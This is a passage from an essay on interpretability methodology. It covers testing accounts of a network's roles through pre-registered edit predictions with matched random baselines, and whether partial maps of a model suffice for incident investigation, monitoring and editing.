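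### Predicting the side effects first

Nobody can check an account of a trained network against source code, so we can trust the account only if its predictions are correct. A successful edit alone is weak evidence for it. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) demonstrated this with a method for making a 7-billion-weight model more truthful.

The method picks the 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads whose activity best separates true answers from false ones, and adds a vector to the output of each. Editing these heads this way worked far better than editing random sets of 16. But when Wang and Veitch used gradient descent to find the best edit for each set, many random sets did as well as the chosen heads, and about as well as fine-tuning across all layers. Five of the 24 random heads they edited one at a time also matched that result. The original vectors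 came from the same measurements used to choose the heads, which probably put every other head at a disadvantage.

A fair test of an account could go like this:

1. Before editing, write down the change to the weights, the outputs that should change and by how much, and the related outputs that should stay the same. Include some wordings on which the edit should fail.
2. Apply the edit once, without adjusting it on the test prompts.
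3. Make random edits of the same size, and also let a search or gradient descent find the best edit of that size at random places and at the named place.
4. Compare all the edits on efficacy, generalisation and specificity, then compare the written predictions with what happened.

"The same size" needs a definition that symmetries cannot distort. Rescaling a unit can change how large an edit looks in the weights without changing the edit's effect. A better definition uses both how much the edit changes the layer's output on ordinary text and how many independent values the editor could choose. The account should also state how many candidates the search tried, since the best of many will look good partly by luck.

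The predictions matter most because a search can find edits that succeed as often as those based on the account. Suppose the account lists 20 of 200 related prompts as likely to change, and 15 of them are among the 25 that do. A random choice of 20 would include 2.5 of those 25 on average. A stronger baseline is to choose the 20 prompts whose internal vectors overlap most with the edited prompt's, which requires no knowledge of roles. If the account can't predict the changes better than this baseline, its descriptions of roles add nothing to the overlap formula.

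Earlier studies have carried out parts of this test. Guo and colleagues matched the sizes of the parts they edited and included randomly chosen parts. Li and colleagues reconstructed a rule from an edited network, and the rule correctly predicted success or failure in 2,000 episodes. Combining the two approaches in a language model, with the predictions written before the edits, would show whether an account of roles is good enough to guide editing.

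### Whether a partial map is enough

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at decomposing models into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, it has shifted towards work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It did so partly because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text reveals less, and partly because of the need to investigate why models have behaved badly in particular incidents. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

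A partial map can be enough for investigating incidents and monitoring. An investigator who finds the internal signal behind one incident can check it against that incident, and a monitor can be useful even if it misses some cases. Similarly, Rushing and Nanda argue that partial self-repair seldom completely hides the main parts involved in a task, because a few parts usually matter far more than the rest.

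A map used for editing must be more complete, because the harm may come from the parts it leaves out. In the example with two duplicates, an editor whose map shows only one unit would wrongly expect that deleting it will change the decision. Hindustan Times reports Neel Nanda's worry that nobody can guarantee they have found everything a neuron does. A partial map is then worse than no map if it leads the editor to skip the test.

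Still, a partial account of the network can support a guarantee if it also states a limit on what the missing parts could do. Suppose the account lists both duplicate units and shows that everything else writes at most 1 towards the decision. Deleting both units is then certain to produce "no". If the rest could write 3, the editor knows that the same deletion might not produce "no".

For language models, such limits are still very loose. The decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues comes closest, but the longer they searched for harmful ways to weaken the supposedly unimportant pieces, the more damage they found.
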